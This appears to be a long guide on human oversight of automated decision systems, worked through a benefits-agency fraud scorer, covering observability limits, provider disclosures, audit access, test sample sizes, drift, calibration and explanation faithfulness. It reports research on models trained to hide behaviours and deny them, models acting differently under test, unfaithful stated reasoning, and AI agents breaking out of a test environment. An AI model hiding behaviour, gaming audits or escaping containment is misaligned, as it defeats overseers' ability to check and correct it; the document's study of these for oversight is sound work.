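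If 1% of cases are faulty, blocking stops 99 good payments for each bad one, so it is worthwhile only if an overpayment does more than 99 times as much harm as withholding a correct payment. In general, if a share q of cases is faulty, the ratio of good to bad payments stopped is (1 − q)/q, however skilful or attentive the clerk is.

Showing the date of the income record beside the score would be a small change to the screen, and it would let the clerk tell the two histories apart and block only the faulty payments.

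Most real signs are less reliable than a date. A warning might appear on 90% of faulty payments and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 payments, 100 of them faulty, it would flag 90 faulty payments and 495 sound ones. Blocking every flagged payment would stop 5.5 sound payments for each faulty one and still let ten faulty ones through. The theorem shows only that exact enforcement is still impossible, which is little help in deciding whether the warning is good enough. Signal detection theory is more useful for that decision because it deals with the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to inaccurate and unfair outputs.

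### A procedure for each danger

Calculating what a supervisor can enforce across an entire system is rarely practical. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have about ten million combined states. Analyzing one danger at a time is much easier.

An assessor starts by listing the dangers. Complaints, records of past errors and the provider's instructions are good places to look for them. The assessor writes each danger as a sequence of events that ends in harm, such as "The system holds an honest person's claim, the payment date passes, and the person cannot pay the rent." A sequence shows where somebody could step in, whereas "The system is unfair" is too vague to use. The assessor then marks the last event in each sequence that the supervisor could block.

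The next task is to name an outward sign that appears early enough before that event for the supervisor to act. Gaube and colleagues list several kinds, including outputs that break a rule of the field, a change in the usual spread of outputs, disagreement with an outside benchmark, and cases that differ from those the system was trained on. A claimant's complaint is also an outward sign, but it arrives after the harm and can help only with later cases.

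Then the assessor asks whether harmless operation gives the same sign. In *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three answers to whether a system is heading for a critical state: yes, no and uncertain. The answer is "yes" only if every situation that fits the observations leads there, so the supervisor can then block the system without stopping anything harmless. If the answer is "uncertain", the assessor needs to estimate how many harmless cases give the sign for each harmful one, ideally from a sample of past cases with known outcomes.

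If the outward sign of a danger is missing or ambiguous, the organisation can add a sensor, narrow the permitted use, accept the drawbacks of blocking, or decline to deploy the system.

A sensor can be anything that makes two histories look different, such as a date on a screen or a phone call to an employer. Ramadge and Wonham give an example in which a missing sensor causes delay. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never occupy the same section, but no detector registers when a vehicle passes from section one to section two. In their solution, the second vehicle has to wait in the station until the first has reached section four. With the extra detector, it could set off as soon as the first had left section one, and wait at a stoplight there. Some of the delay comes from a simplification that makes the solution easier to compute, but some would remain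 without that simplification.

Narrowing the use means ruling out some of the histories, so that those left are easier to tell apart. There may be several ways to do this and no best one. Suppose the agency's system can change a claimant's bank details without the clerk seeing it, and can also make payments. Either action is harmless alone, but a payment after an unseen change may go to a thief. The agency can safely permit automatic changes or automatic payments, but not both, because the clerk would never know whether a payment followed a change. It has to decide which function it needs more. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, explain that two sets of histories can each be observable when their combination is not, so there is generally no largest safe set.

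Blocking harmless cases along with harmful ones makes sense when the harm is severe and the harmless cases are few or easy to postpone. If the harm is severe, there is no usable sign of it, and blocking would stop most of the system's useful work, the organisation should not deploy the system for that task.

### Three dangers in the benefits agency

The table applies the procedure to the fraud system. The discussion below the table uses invented figures, but an agency could estimate its own from past claims. We assume that the system pays 9,700 claims a day and holds 300.

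| Danger | Outward sign before the harm | Does harmless operation give the same sign? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system holds the claim of an honest person who has just moved house | High score and a recent change of address | Yes, since some fraudulent claimants have also moved | Add a sensor: confirm the address before the payment date |
| The system pays a fraudulent claim with consistent forged documents | None beyond a low score and a tidy file | Yes, in almost every honest claim | Narrow automatic payment to small claims and accept the remaining loss |
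| The system holds claims from one group more often without good reason | None in a single file; a gap in rates across many files | Sometimes, since groups may differ in relevant ways | Have someone track rates by group, with the power to suspend the system |

An honest claimant who has just moved is the easiest to protect. The harm occurs when the payment date passes, so a clerk who gets the file a day earlier can still prevent it. The score and the change of address do not show whether the claim is honest, but a call to the landlord may. If 60 held claims a day involve a recent move and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take ten hours a day, slightly more than one clerk can do.

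Forged documents are harder to detect, because the clerk sees the same low score and tidy file as in thousands of honest claims. If 40 of the 9,700 paid claims are of this kind, blocking them all would stop about 240 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Suppose that only 600 of the paid claims exceed €1,000, and that these include 30 of the 40 frauds. If the agency limits automatic payment to smaller claims and asks employers to confirm the larger ones, it delays 19 honest claims for each fraudulent one. The checks would occupy about twelve clerks. The agency would have to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining ten frauds a day, which would cost at most €10,000 in total.

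Discrimination may leave no trace in any single file. Suppose two groups each make 5,000 claims a day, and the system holds 175 claims from one and 125 from the other. A clerk who reads fifty files, half from each group, would expect about one held claim from each and could not notice the difference. Someone who counts the whole day's decisions would see a gap of 50, when chance alone would typically produce one of about 17. For a group that makes only 200 claims a day, equally strong evidence would take about two weeks to collect. In the theory's terms, the clerk and the person counting have different projections of the same system, and only the projection of the person counting retains the sign.

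Even the person counting sees the gap only after the system has held as many as 50 extra claims, so they can protect only later claimants. To see the gap before anyone is harmed, the agency would have to run the system on old claims, without holding anyone's money, and compare the rates.

A gap in rates does not prove discrimination, because one group may submit more fraudulent claims. The share of each group's held claims that turn out to be honest is more informative, but the agency learns this only after investigating. Somebody also has to judge how large a gap is acceptable. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses Langer and colleagues' example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's minimum for fairness, yet the deployer may conclude that the process was fair. With so few candidates, a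 single different choice would have closed the gap.

An agency can track such rates only if it records which group people belong to and how their cases end. In October 2026 a British MP, Ben Spencer, asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic (such as sex or race). The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The following month it was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff are to make all the decisions, but if they review only the claims the model selects, they cannot tell from those claims alone whether it selects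 some groups too often.

### Where the theory fits badly

The theory assumes that somebody knows L, the full set of possible histories. An engineer can write L down for a machine with a few dozen states, but nobody can do this for a neural network that scores claims or an agent that writes its own commands. An assessor of such a system can therefore miss a danger, or fail to think of a harmless case that gives the same sign as a dangerous one.

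If an assessor finds two real cases that looked identical to the clerk, one harmful and one harmless, then no supervisor with the same view could have told them apart, however the system works inside. To be certain that a sign appears only before harm, the assessor would have to know about every harmless case. A sample of past cases can only make this more probable, and it may stop being true when the provider retrains the system.

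Liu and colleagues try to do without a known model. They start from observed histories and from histories that prior knowledge rules out. Because many models fit the same data, they look for a supervisor that works for all of them. Further observations rule out more models. But this supervisor can aim only for completed tasks that someone has already observed, which is a severe restriction for a system that meets new cases every day.

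Another approach is to model only the surroundings of the learned system. For software agents, Gu and Zhu model the tools, approvals and budgets but not the language model that proposes actions. Each approval is valid for only one action, so the agent cannot reuse it, whatever its reasoning. They prove that the running system stays safe under four assumptions: the initial record is correct, every step updates it correctly, it distinguishes all the unsafe states, and no action or outside event bypasses the checks. If the software mistakes a command to delete the live database for one to delete a test copy, for example, the proof no longer applies. The guarantee also does not cover the content of a permitted action, such as a hidden weakness in a program the agent is allowed to release.

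The basic theory also leaves out time and probability. Ramadge and Wonham consider only the order of events, so a sign that appears a tenth of a second before the harm counts as early enough, even though no person could react that fast. A rule about rates, such as "hold equal shares of honest claims from both groups", also fits the theory poorly, because no single hold breaks it. To cover these gaps, the procedure includes questions about the time available to act and the ratio of harmless to harmful cases.

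Cui and colleagues report that engineers have used supervisory control for production systems, groups of robots, and canal locks with bridges. Fewer applications are documented for supervisors who see only some events. In 2018, Wonham and colleagues wrote that a large catalogue of realistic applications had yet to emerge for this case, though they considered the results useful in many instances.

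Finally, the supervisor in the theory applies its rule correctly every time and never tires. People do tire, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) criticises over-optimistic assumptions about how well they monitor automated decisions. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective supervisor. Two of them, causal power and knowledge, correspond roughly to controllability and observability in the theory, but self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart there. A clerk cannot reliably prevent a danger that a perfect supervisor with the same view and powers could not prevent, and may also miss dangers that the perfect supervisor would stop.

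## Getting information from the provider and testing the system yourself

A clerk can rely on an outward sign only if someone has worked out how often it is wrong. An agency that buys its fraud system can ask the provider for this error rate, or it can run claims through the system and compare the results with the correct answers. It usually has to do both, because the provider knows how the system was built, but only the agency sees the claims that come in each day.

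### What to ask for

Each item in the table helps the clerk to observe, judge or intervene.

| What to obtain | Example for the fraud system | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and exclusions | Suitable for employees, not for the self-employed | Judging whether the score applies to this claim at all |
| Error rates by group and condition | Wrong holds among people who have recently moved | Judging how much weight to give a score |
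| Known failures | Uses last year's income record when an update runs late | Observing, by knowing what to look for |
| Meaning of the score | A probability or a rank | Judging |
| Logs | Score, system version, date of each record, clerk's action | Observing patterns, and checking that an intervention worked |
| Notice of updates | Date, changes made, new test results | Observing, by knowing when old experience no longer applies |
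| A contact who can inspect the system | An engineer who can trace a single decision | Intervening, when the fault needs repair |

The law requires providers to supply instructions for use that cover much of this list. But the European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and to describe only the changes they planned before the system's first assessment. The contact details they must supply could be those of a sales office. The agency should therefore use the purchase contract to require error rates for each group, notice of every update and a named engineer to contact.

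Error rates need the most care, because the same system can have very different rates depending on which decisions are counted. Suppose the agency's 100 wrong decisions a day consist of 60 holds on honest claims and 40 payments on fraudulent ones, and the system holds 300 claims in all. The provider can truthfully call the system 99% accurate, but one hold in five is wrong (60 of 300) and one fraudulent claim in seven is paid (40 of 280). A clerk who reviews held claims needs the one-in-five figure.

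Logs let someone reconstruct events that nobody was watching. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on logging, groups the triggers for a log entry into ordinary operation (a software error, an unusual input), automated monitoring (signs of bias or of changing performance) and human intervention. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what to record until the system is running, so the agency should be able to ask for new kinds of entries later. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, adds that error entries should record the error's severity and how the system recovered.

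*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, versions and errors and neglect the people involved, although many serious failures come from confusion about who is checking what. It proposes recording each transfer of authority, each check and who owns the final decision. In the agency, a record of whether the clerk opened the case file before accepting the score would be easy to add and informative.

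Some evidence also disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that systems rarely save the full text a language model processed to produce an output, and that the documents it drew on may change afterwards. The agency should save a copy of the income record the system used, because the database may hold a corrected one by the time a claimant complains.

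### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Decisions that conflict with the file, changes in the number of holds | How close a decision was |
| Outputs with scores | Borderline cases and, once outcomes are known, whether scores match reality | Whether scores are reliable for unfamiliar cases |
| Logs | The order of events, the data and version used, patterns across many files | How the system would have treated a different case |
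| Query access for testing | Answers to chosen cases, including ones that have not yet arisen | Failures nobody thought to test, or whether the same system is in service |
| Inspection by a trusted third party | Whatever the terms allow, such as training data, code, internal test results and calculations | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Full weights | Every calculation, and the effect of retraining, on a copy that nobody else can alter | How the provider trained the system, or a readable account of its reasons |

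Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has logs and the documents the assistant consults, so it can check whether someone planted false information in them, but it cannot tell whether someone corrupted the training data, which only the provider can examine. A regulator who could see only inputs and outputs would reach the least certain conclusion of the three parties.

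### Is query access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. They can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and may miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that the system has none. With access to the weights, auditors can calculate which change to an input would do the most damage, look for internal traces of a sensitive attribute, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Code, training data and internal test results also help auditors decide where to look.

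In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least query access. Models trained on the same data can behave differently, so inspecting the data does not establish how the finished model behaves, whereas queries test the model itself. Queries also expose little of the provider's technology, and the same test works after the provider changes the model's design. Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about the developers' intentions and that some audits need more. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how often an auditor should go beyond queries.

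The results of a query audit may not match the system's behaviour in practice, because a provider could give auditors specially prepared answers, and some recent models behave differently when they detect a test. Cen and Alur are therefore too confident in treating the match as guaranteed.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor's access matters by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what each could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries helped much more than access to the model's internals, as expected, since the gap is defined by outputs. When the task was to detect that a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, auditors that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance,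 however many queries they made. Seeing the model's internal calculations raised their success substantially.

Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection in four large language models. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors without internal access scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations, while those with access to a single internal layer scored 0.92 with only 100. But even the detectors with the most access fell from an average of 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were absent from their training, so deep access does not make a detector trustworthy on new problems.

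Evidence on whether deeper access helps is mixed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text. That tool needs only queries, but a deployer whose contract covers only a chat window could not use it. Tools that read the model's internals helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best query tools. This is partly because the agent often failed to use good evidence it had, so a better investigator might get more out of internal access. In an earlier contest that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with weights and training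 data found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

Query access lets the benefits agency measure error rates and differences between groups, but it does not establish that the provider answers test queries honestly. As an easy partial check, the agency can resubmit claims that the system has already scored in service and see whether the scores match.

### Secrecy, security and the clerk's needs

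Providers have good reasons to keep their models closed. Outsiders can use queries to copy some of a model's abilities or extract training data, and weights on a deployer's server could leak. In fraud detection, a list of the claims that the system misjudges would also help fraudsters.

Most of the information a clerk needs, however, reveals little about how the model works. Nobody could rebuild the model from its error rates, exclusions and update dates, so a provider that cites trade secrecy to withhold error rates is protecting its sales more than its technology. Known blind spots are more sensitive, but the provider can disclose them to the agency's staff in confidence.

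If answering a question requires access to the model's internals, the agency can ask the provider to admit an inspector instead of handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms on the provider's premises, confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors, and interfaces that run an inspector's analysis without letting anyone copy the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving each reviewer only the access their task requires and having technical evaluators work in rooms with no outside network connection. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest a dedicated liaison to reduce the burden on the provider's staff. They would match access to the stakes, with queries for a minor update and full internal access for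 a major jump in capability.

The terms of an inspection matter as much as the level of access. After AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days and seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. An agency that relies on an inspector should find out who chose the questions, which version the inspector examined, and who could edit the findings.

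### Testing with known cases

The most direct test is to run the system on claims whose correct outcome the agency knows. The agency should draw these at random from all claims, including those the system would pay. Held claims get investigated anyway, but testing only those would not show what fraud the system misses. The claims should also be newer than the provider's training data, since the system may have learned the answers to older ones.

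If the system's true error rate were 1%, the chance that it would decide all n independent test claims correctly would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If the system decides 299 such claims without an error, the agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Kaur (2026) gives the same figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. As a rule of thumb, after n claims without an error, the agency can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If a thorough investigation takes two hours per claim, testing 299 claims takes about 600 hours.

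At 10,000 decisions a day, an error rate just below 1% still means almost 100 errors a day. The rate is also an average, so the agency needs another 299 cases for each group it wants to make the same claim about. To show that a disastrous error happens less than once in 100,000 cases, it would need about 300,000 tests without one. Kaur concludes that evidence about rare and severe failures has to come from something other than larger tests of this kind.

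The cases must also be independent and resemble real work. Near-copies of one claim provide little more evidence than a single case. Similarly, Kaur argues that further cases add little if the system recognises the test and adopts one strategy throughout.

The test is also hard to pass. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass only one time in twenty, and one with a rate of 0.1% would still fail about a quarter of the time. The agency could allow one error if it used 473 cases, but it must decide this before testing. A tester who keeps adding cases after each error until the total looks acceptable cannot claim 95% confidence.

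Estimating the error rate is often more useful than proving that it lies below a limit. An agency that expects a rate of about 1% and wants to know it to within half a percentage point needs roughly 1,540 cases, according to the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). The paper also explains how to correct for a test set whose mix of cases differs from real work. Suppose people who have recently moved make 6% of claims, and the system gets 6% of their claims and 0.7% of all others wrong. A test set with equal numbers of claims from each group would show an error rate of more than 3%. Weighting the two error rates by each group's share of real claims gives the correct figure of about 1%.

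A software agent can fail in so many ways that its tester may care more about kinds of failure nobody has seen than about those already found. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic method, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 test runs produced four such kinds, the estimated chance that the next run reveals a new one is about 4 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever they stop testing. The researchers tried it on records of real sessions with coding agents. It does not limit how much damage a new kind of failure would do.

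### Testing with pairs

To find out whether a particular feature affects the score, the agency can submit the same claim twice with only that feature changed. For example, it might copy 1,000 real claims and add a recent change of address to each copy. If the system always gives the same answer to the same claim, any difference must come from the address change. If 24 payments become holds and 6 holds become payments, the address change causes a net 18 extra holds per 1,000 such claims. If the system's answers vary from run to run, as those of language models often do, the agency needs to run each version several times.

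Paired tests can miss indirect discrimination. Changing a claimant's recorded nationality may leave every score the same, while the system still penalises a postcode or a type of job that is common among migrants, so the tester should also compare rates across real groups. Paired tests can also produce claims that could not exist, such as a pensioner with a student's income, and the system's answers to those are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary claims.

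### Updates and drift

After an update, the result of the 299 cases no longer applies, because the agency tested a different system. It can test the new version with the same claims if the provider has never seen the correct answers and the claims still resemble current ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that unannounced updates prevent investigators from reproducing earlier behaviour, and they list reliable proof of which version is running as an unsolved problem for outsiders. The agency can detect some unannounced updates by submitting fifty saved claims every night. If a system that normally repeats its scores gives a new one, something has changed. But a provider could alter the system in ways that those claims do not reveal. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that larger audits reduce the room for such manipulation but do not eliminate it.

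Performance can also decline while the system stays the same, because the world changes around it. This is called drift. For example, fraudsters adopt new methods, or a new law brings in claimants with unfamiliar kinds of income.

The easiest way to look for drift is to count outputs. If the system normally holds 300 of 10,000 claims a day, chance alone would rarely take the number below about 250 or above about 350. A day with 400 holds is worth investigating, though the cause may be a real wave of fraud. Counting also misses drift that leaves the total unchanged, as when the system still holds 300 claims a day but more of them are the wrong ones.

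Only a sample with known outcomes can detect a rise in the system's error rate. Suppose the agency investigates 50 random claims each working day, or 250 a week, and raises an alarm if it finds seven or more errors in a week. At the usual error rate of 1%, a false alarm would occur in about one week in 70. If the rate tripled, the alarm would sound in about six weeks out of ten, so the agency would probably notice within two weeks. By then the system would have made thousands of wrong decisions. A smaller rise would take longer to detect.

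### When a score of 90 means 90%

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. The agency can check this by investigating a random sample of claims from each range of scores. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Average score | Claims investigated | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |
| 25–49 | 36 | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| 50–79 | 66 | 200 | 80 (40%) |
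| 80–100 | 92 | 200 | 160 (80%) |

The scores rank the claims correctly but exaggerate the risk. A clerk who took the top scores literally would expect 8% of the held claims to be honest, or 24 of the day's 300. The real figure is 20%, or 60. The agency can correct this without changing the model by displaying the observed percentage next to the score.

Even the corrected figure is an average. Suppose 40 of the 200 claims in the top row came from people who had recently moved, and only 16 of those were fraudulent, compared with 144 of the other 160. The same score then means a 40% chance of fraud for someone who has moved and a 90% chance for everyone else. The agency should make a separate table for any group it suspects the system misjudges, and collect enough cases to fill it.

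The agency has no table to consult for unfamiliar claims. A neural network produces a score for any input, and its usual training does not move the score towards "unsure" when a claim is unlike any it has learned from. If the agency starts to receive claims from people paid through a delivery app, the system may give them scores of 95 because their irregular income resembles past fraud, though that resemblance may not indicate fraud in this group. Monitoring software can flag inputs outside the range of the training data, but it misses some unfamiliar cases, particularly those where each detail is ordinary and only the combination is new. Until the agency has investigated enough claims of the new kind, its clerks should decide them from the file and ignore the score.

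## Choosing explanations that help catch errors

A clerk can learn from error rates how often the system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the claim on the screen. Providers often offer explanations to help the clerk judge individual claims. An explanation is information given with an output to show why the system produced it. It is faithful if it matches what the system computed, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful can lead a clerk to accept a mistake.

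Suppose the fraud system holds every claim that scores 80 or more. It gives a score of 88 to a claim from a cleaner who moved house last month and whose pay varies from week to week. The claim is honest, so the clerk should release it.

### Five explanations for one held claim

Feature weights show how much each fact raised or lowered the score. The simplest way to calculate them is to change one fact at a time. If the score drops from 88 to 48 when a tester replaces the cleaner's new address with a long-standing one, the new address gets a weight of 40. The same method works for images. In an experiment on visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues blacked out one small square of each picture at a time, recorded how much the model's score for its answer changed, and coloured the picture to show the changes. The tester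 only needs to be able to query the model and see its scores.

Weights can mislead when facts matter in combination. Suppose the score also drops to 48 if the cleaner keeps the new address but has steady pay, and stays at 48 if both facts change. The system then adds 40 points only when a recent move and irregular pay occur together, but changing one fact at a time credits 40 points to each. SHAP, a widely used method that averages over the orders in which facts could be added, would credit 20 to each. Either way, the clerk will probably conclude that a recent move raises the score by itself, which is false.

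Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, gives the smallest change to the claim that would alter the result. A program submits altered copies of the claim, finds those that the system would pay, and keeps the one that differs least from the original. This too requires only query access. The clerk might read, "If the claimant had moved more than six months ago, the system would have paid." The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that such information might satisfy a person's right to an explanation. But the system would also have paid if the claimant's pay had been steady. A clerk who sees only the statement about the address may phone the landlord and never notice that the irregular pay comes from a mistake in the income record.

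The agency could also show similar past claims and how they ended. It can pick these from its own records by comparing income, household and address history, but they may not be the claims the system treats as similar. Finding those requires comparing the system's intermediate calculations, which takes internal access. The selection can also mislead, because three detailed stories of fraud look like strong evidence even if 47 other similar claims were honest. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on stock trading in which the system was sometimes confident and wrong. People followed it more often in those cases if they saw past examples than if they saw feature weights or rules.

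Supporting evidence consists of records that bear on the claim itself, such as the cleaner's lease, entry in the population register and payslips. A search program can collect these without access to the scoring system. Because the evidence explains the case rather than the system, it cannot misrepresent how the system works. It can still be out of date or forged, and the clerk will get a one-sided view if the program looks only for records that support the suspicion.

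Finally, a language model can write an explanation in prose, such as "The recent move and irregular pay suggest undeclared income." If a language model made the decision, it can describe its own reasoning. If another kind of model produced the score, the language model can only write a likely explanation based on the file and the score. Because the explanation is just more output, it requires no access to the model's internals, but it may also give a good argument for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

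### Stated reasons and real ones

Researchers can test a model's account of how it reached an answer by adding a hint about the answer to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such a test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In 55.4% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, the working acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither acknowledged it. Someone who read only the visible answer would therefore have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. An agency that uses a language model should ask the provider for the working as well as the visible answer, though the working also sometimes omits what influenced the answer.

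Another approach is to check whether the answer depends on the steps that supposedly led to it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this check to 16 frontier models. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the stated steps were necessary for the answer. The share varied with the model and the task, and was 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model trained to reason at length, on school mathematics problems.

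A step can be unnecessary without being false, because a decision can rest on several reasons that are each sufficient. But a clerk who disproves a stated reason cannot assume that the system would have decided differently without it. It is safer to treat the explanation as an argument about the claim, which the clerk can check, than as a report of what happened inside the model.

### How to tell whether an explanation helps

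An explanation helps oversight if it leads people to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. The agency has to measure the two separately, because overall accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer wrong outputs. Suppose 60 of the day's 300 held claims are honest. Without explanations, the clerks release 24 of these 60, and also release 12 of the 240 fraudulent claims by mistake. They are right about 252 claims, or 84%. With explanations, they release only 18 honest claims and 2 fraudulent ones, so they are right about 256, or 85%. Accuracy has risen, but the clerks catch six fewer of the system's errors, so six more honest claimants wait for their money.

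Asking clerks whether they find the explanations helpful is even less reliable. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve visual puzzles alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, while their confidence barely changed. After the explanation, their confidence rose even though their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

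### Explanations that increased agreement

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them spot the AI's errors.

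Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the answer and confidence alone, and 88% when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, because highlighting made people about five percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious enough to make people cautious.

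*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

The same researchers now run an automated version that covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) draws on 420 papers and again finds that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. This time, however, the gains over people working alone are larger in experiments with explanations. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, since those experiments may differ from the others in other ways. The result does not show that explanations helped anyone to catch errors,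 because people would also do better if they simply agreed more often with a system that is better than they are.

Writing an explanation well does not ensure that people catch errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw its written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style changed accuracy significantly. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, and much of the increase across explanation styles came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive style also slowed people down.

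### Showing the evidence without the verdict

One experiment useful for designing supervision tested the parts of an AI's help separately. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a program that checks facts by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users and that skilled raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. The program ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

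Overall, the program was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people without help on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the program was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3%. An organisation would want to send these sentences to a person. Jain and colleagues then gave different parts of the program's output to separate groups of about 72 people each. The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 sentences.

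| What people saw | When the program was right | When the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

With the fuller help, people agreed with the program more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A verdict and a confidence figure without the reasoning also led people to accept errors. With evidence alone, people did better when the program was right and no worse when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, so the selection seems to have been the useful part. Showing two opposing arguments did not help either, perhaps because people had twice as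 much text to read.

Evidence helped people avoid rejecting right verdicts, but the rise from 61.5% to 64.0% is too small to show that it helped them catch more wrong ones. Still, when people with evidence decided the difficult sentences by majority vote and the program decided the rest, the combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

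In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and individuals were right 82.7% of the time without help. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate on the difficult sentences than no help.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, extended the work to 1,886 questions from nine sources, including long texts, expert science and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and did not repeat the evidence-only condition. On questions where the AI had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the AI was wrong.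 People also tended to favour the first answer, even when the second was correct.

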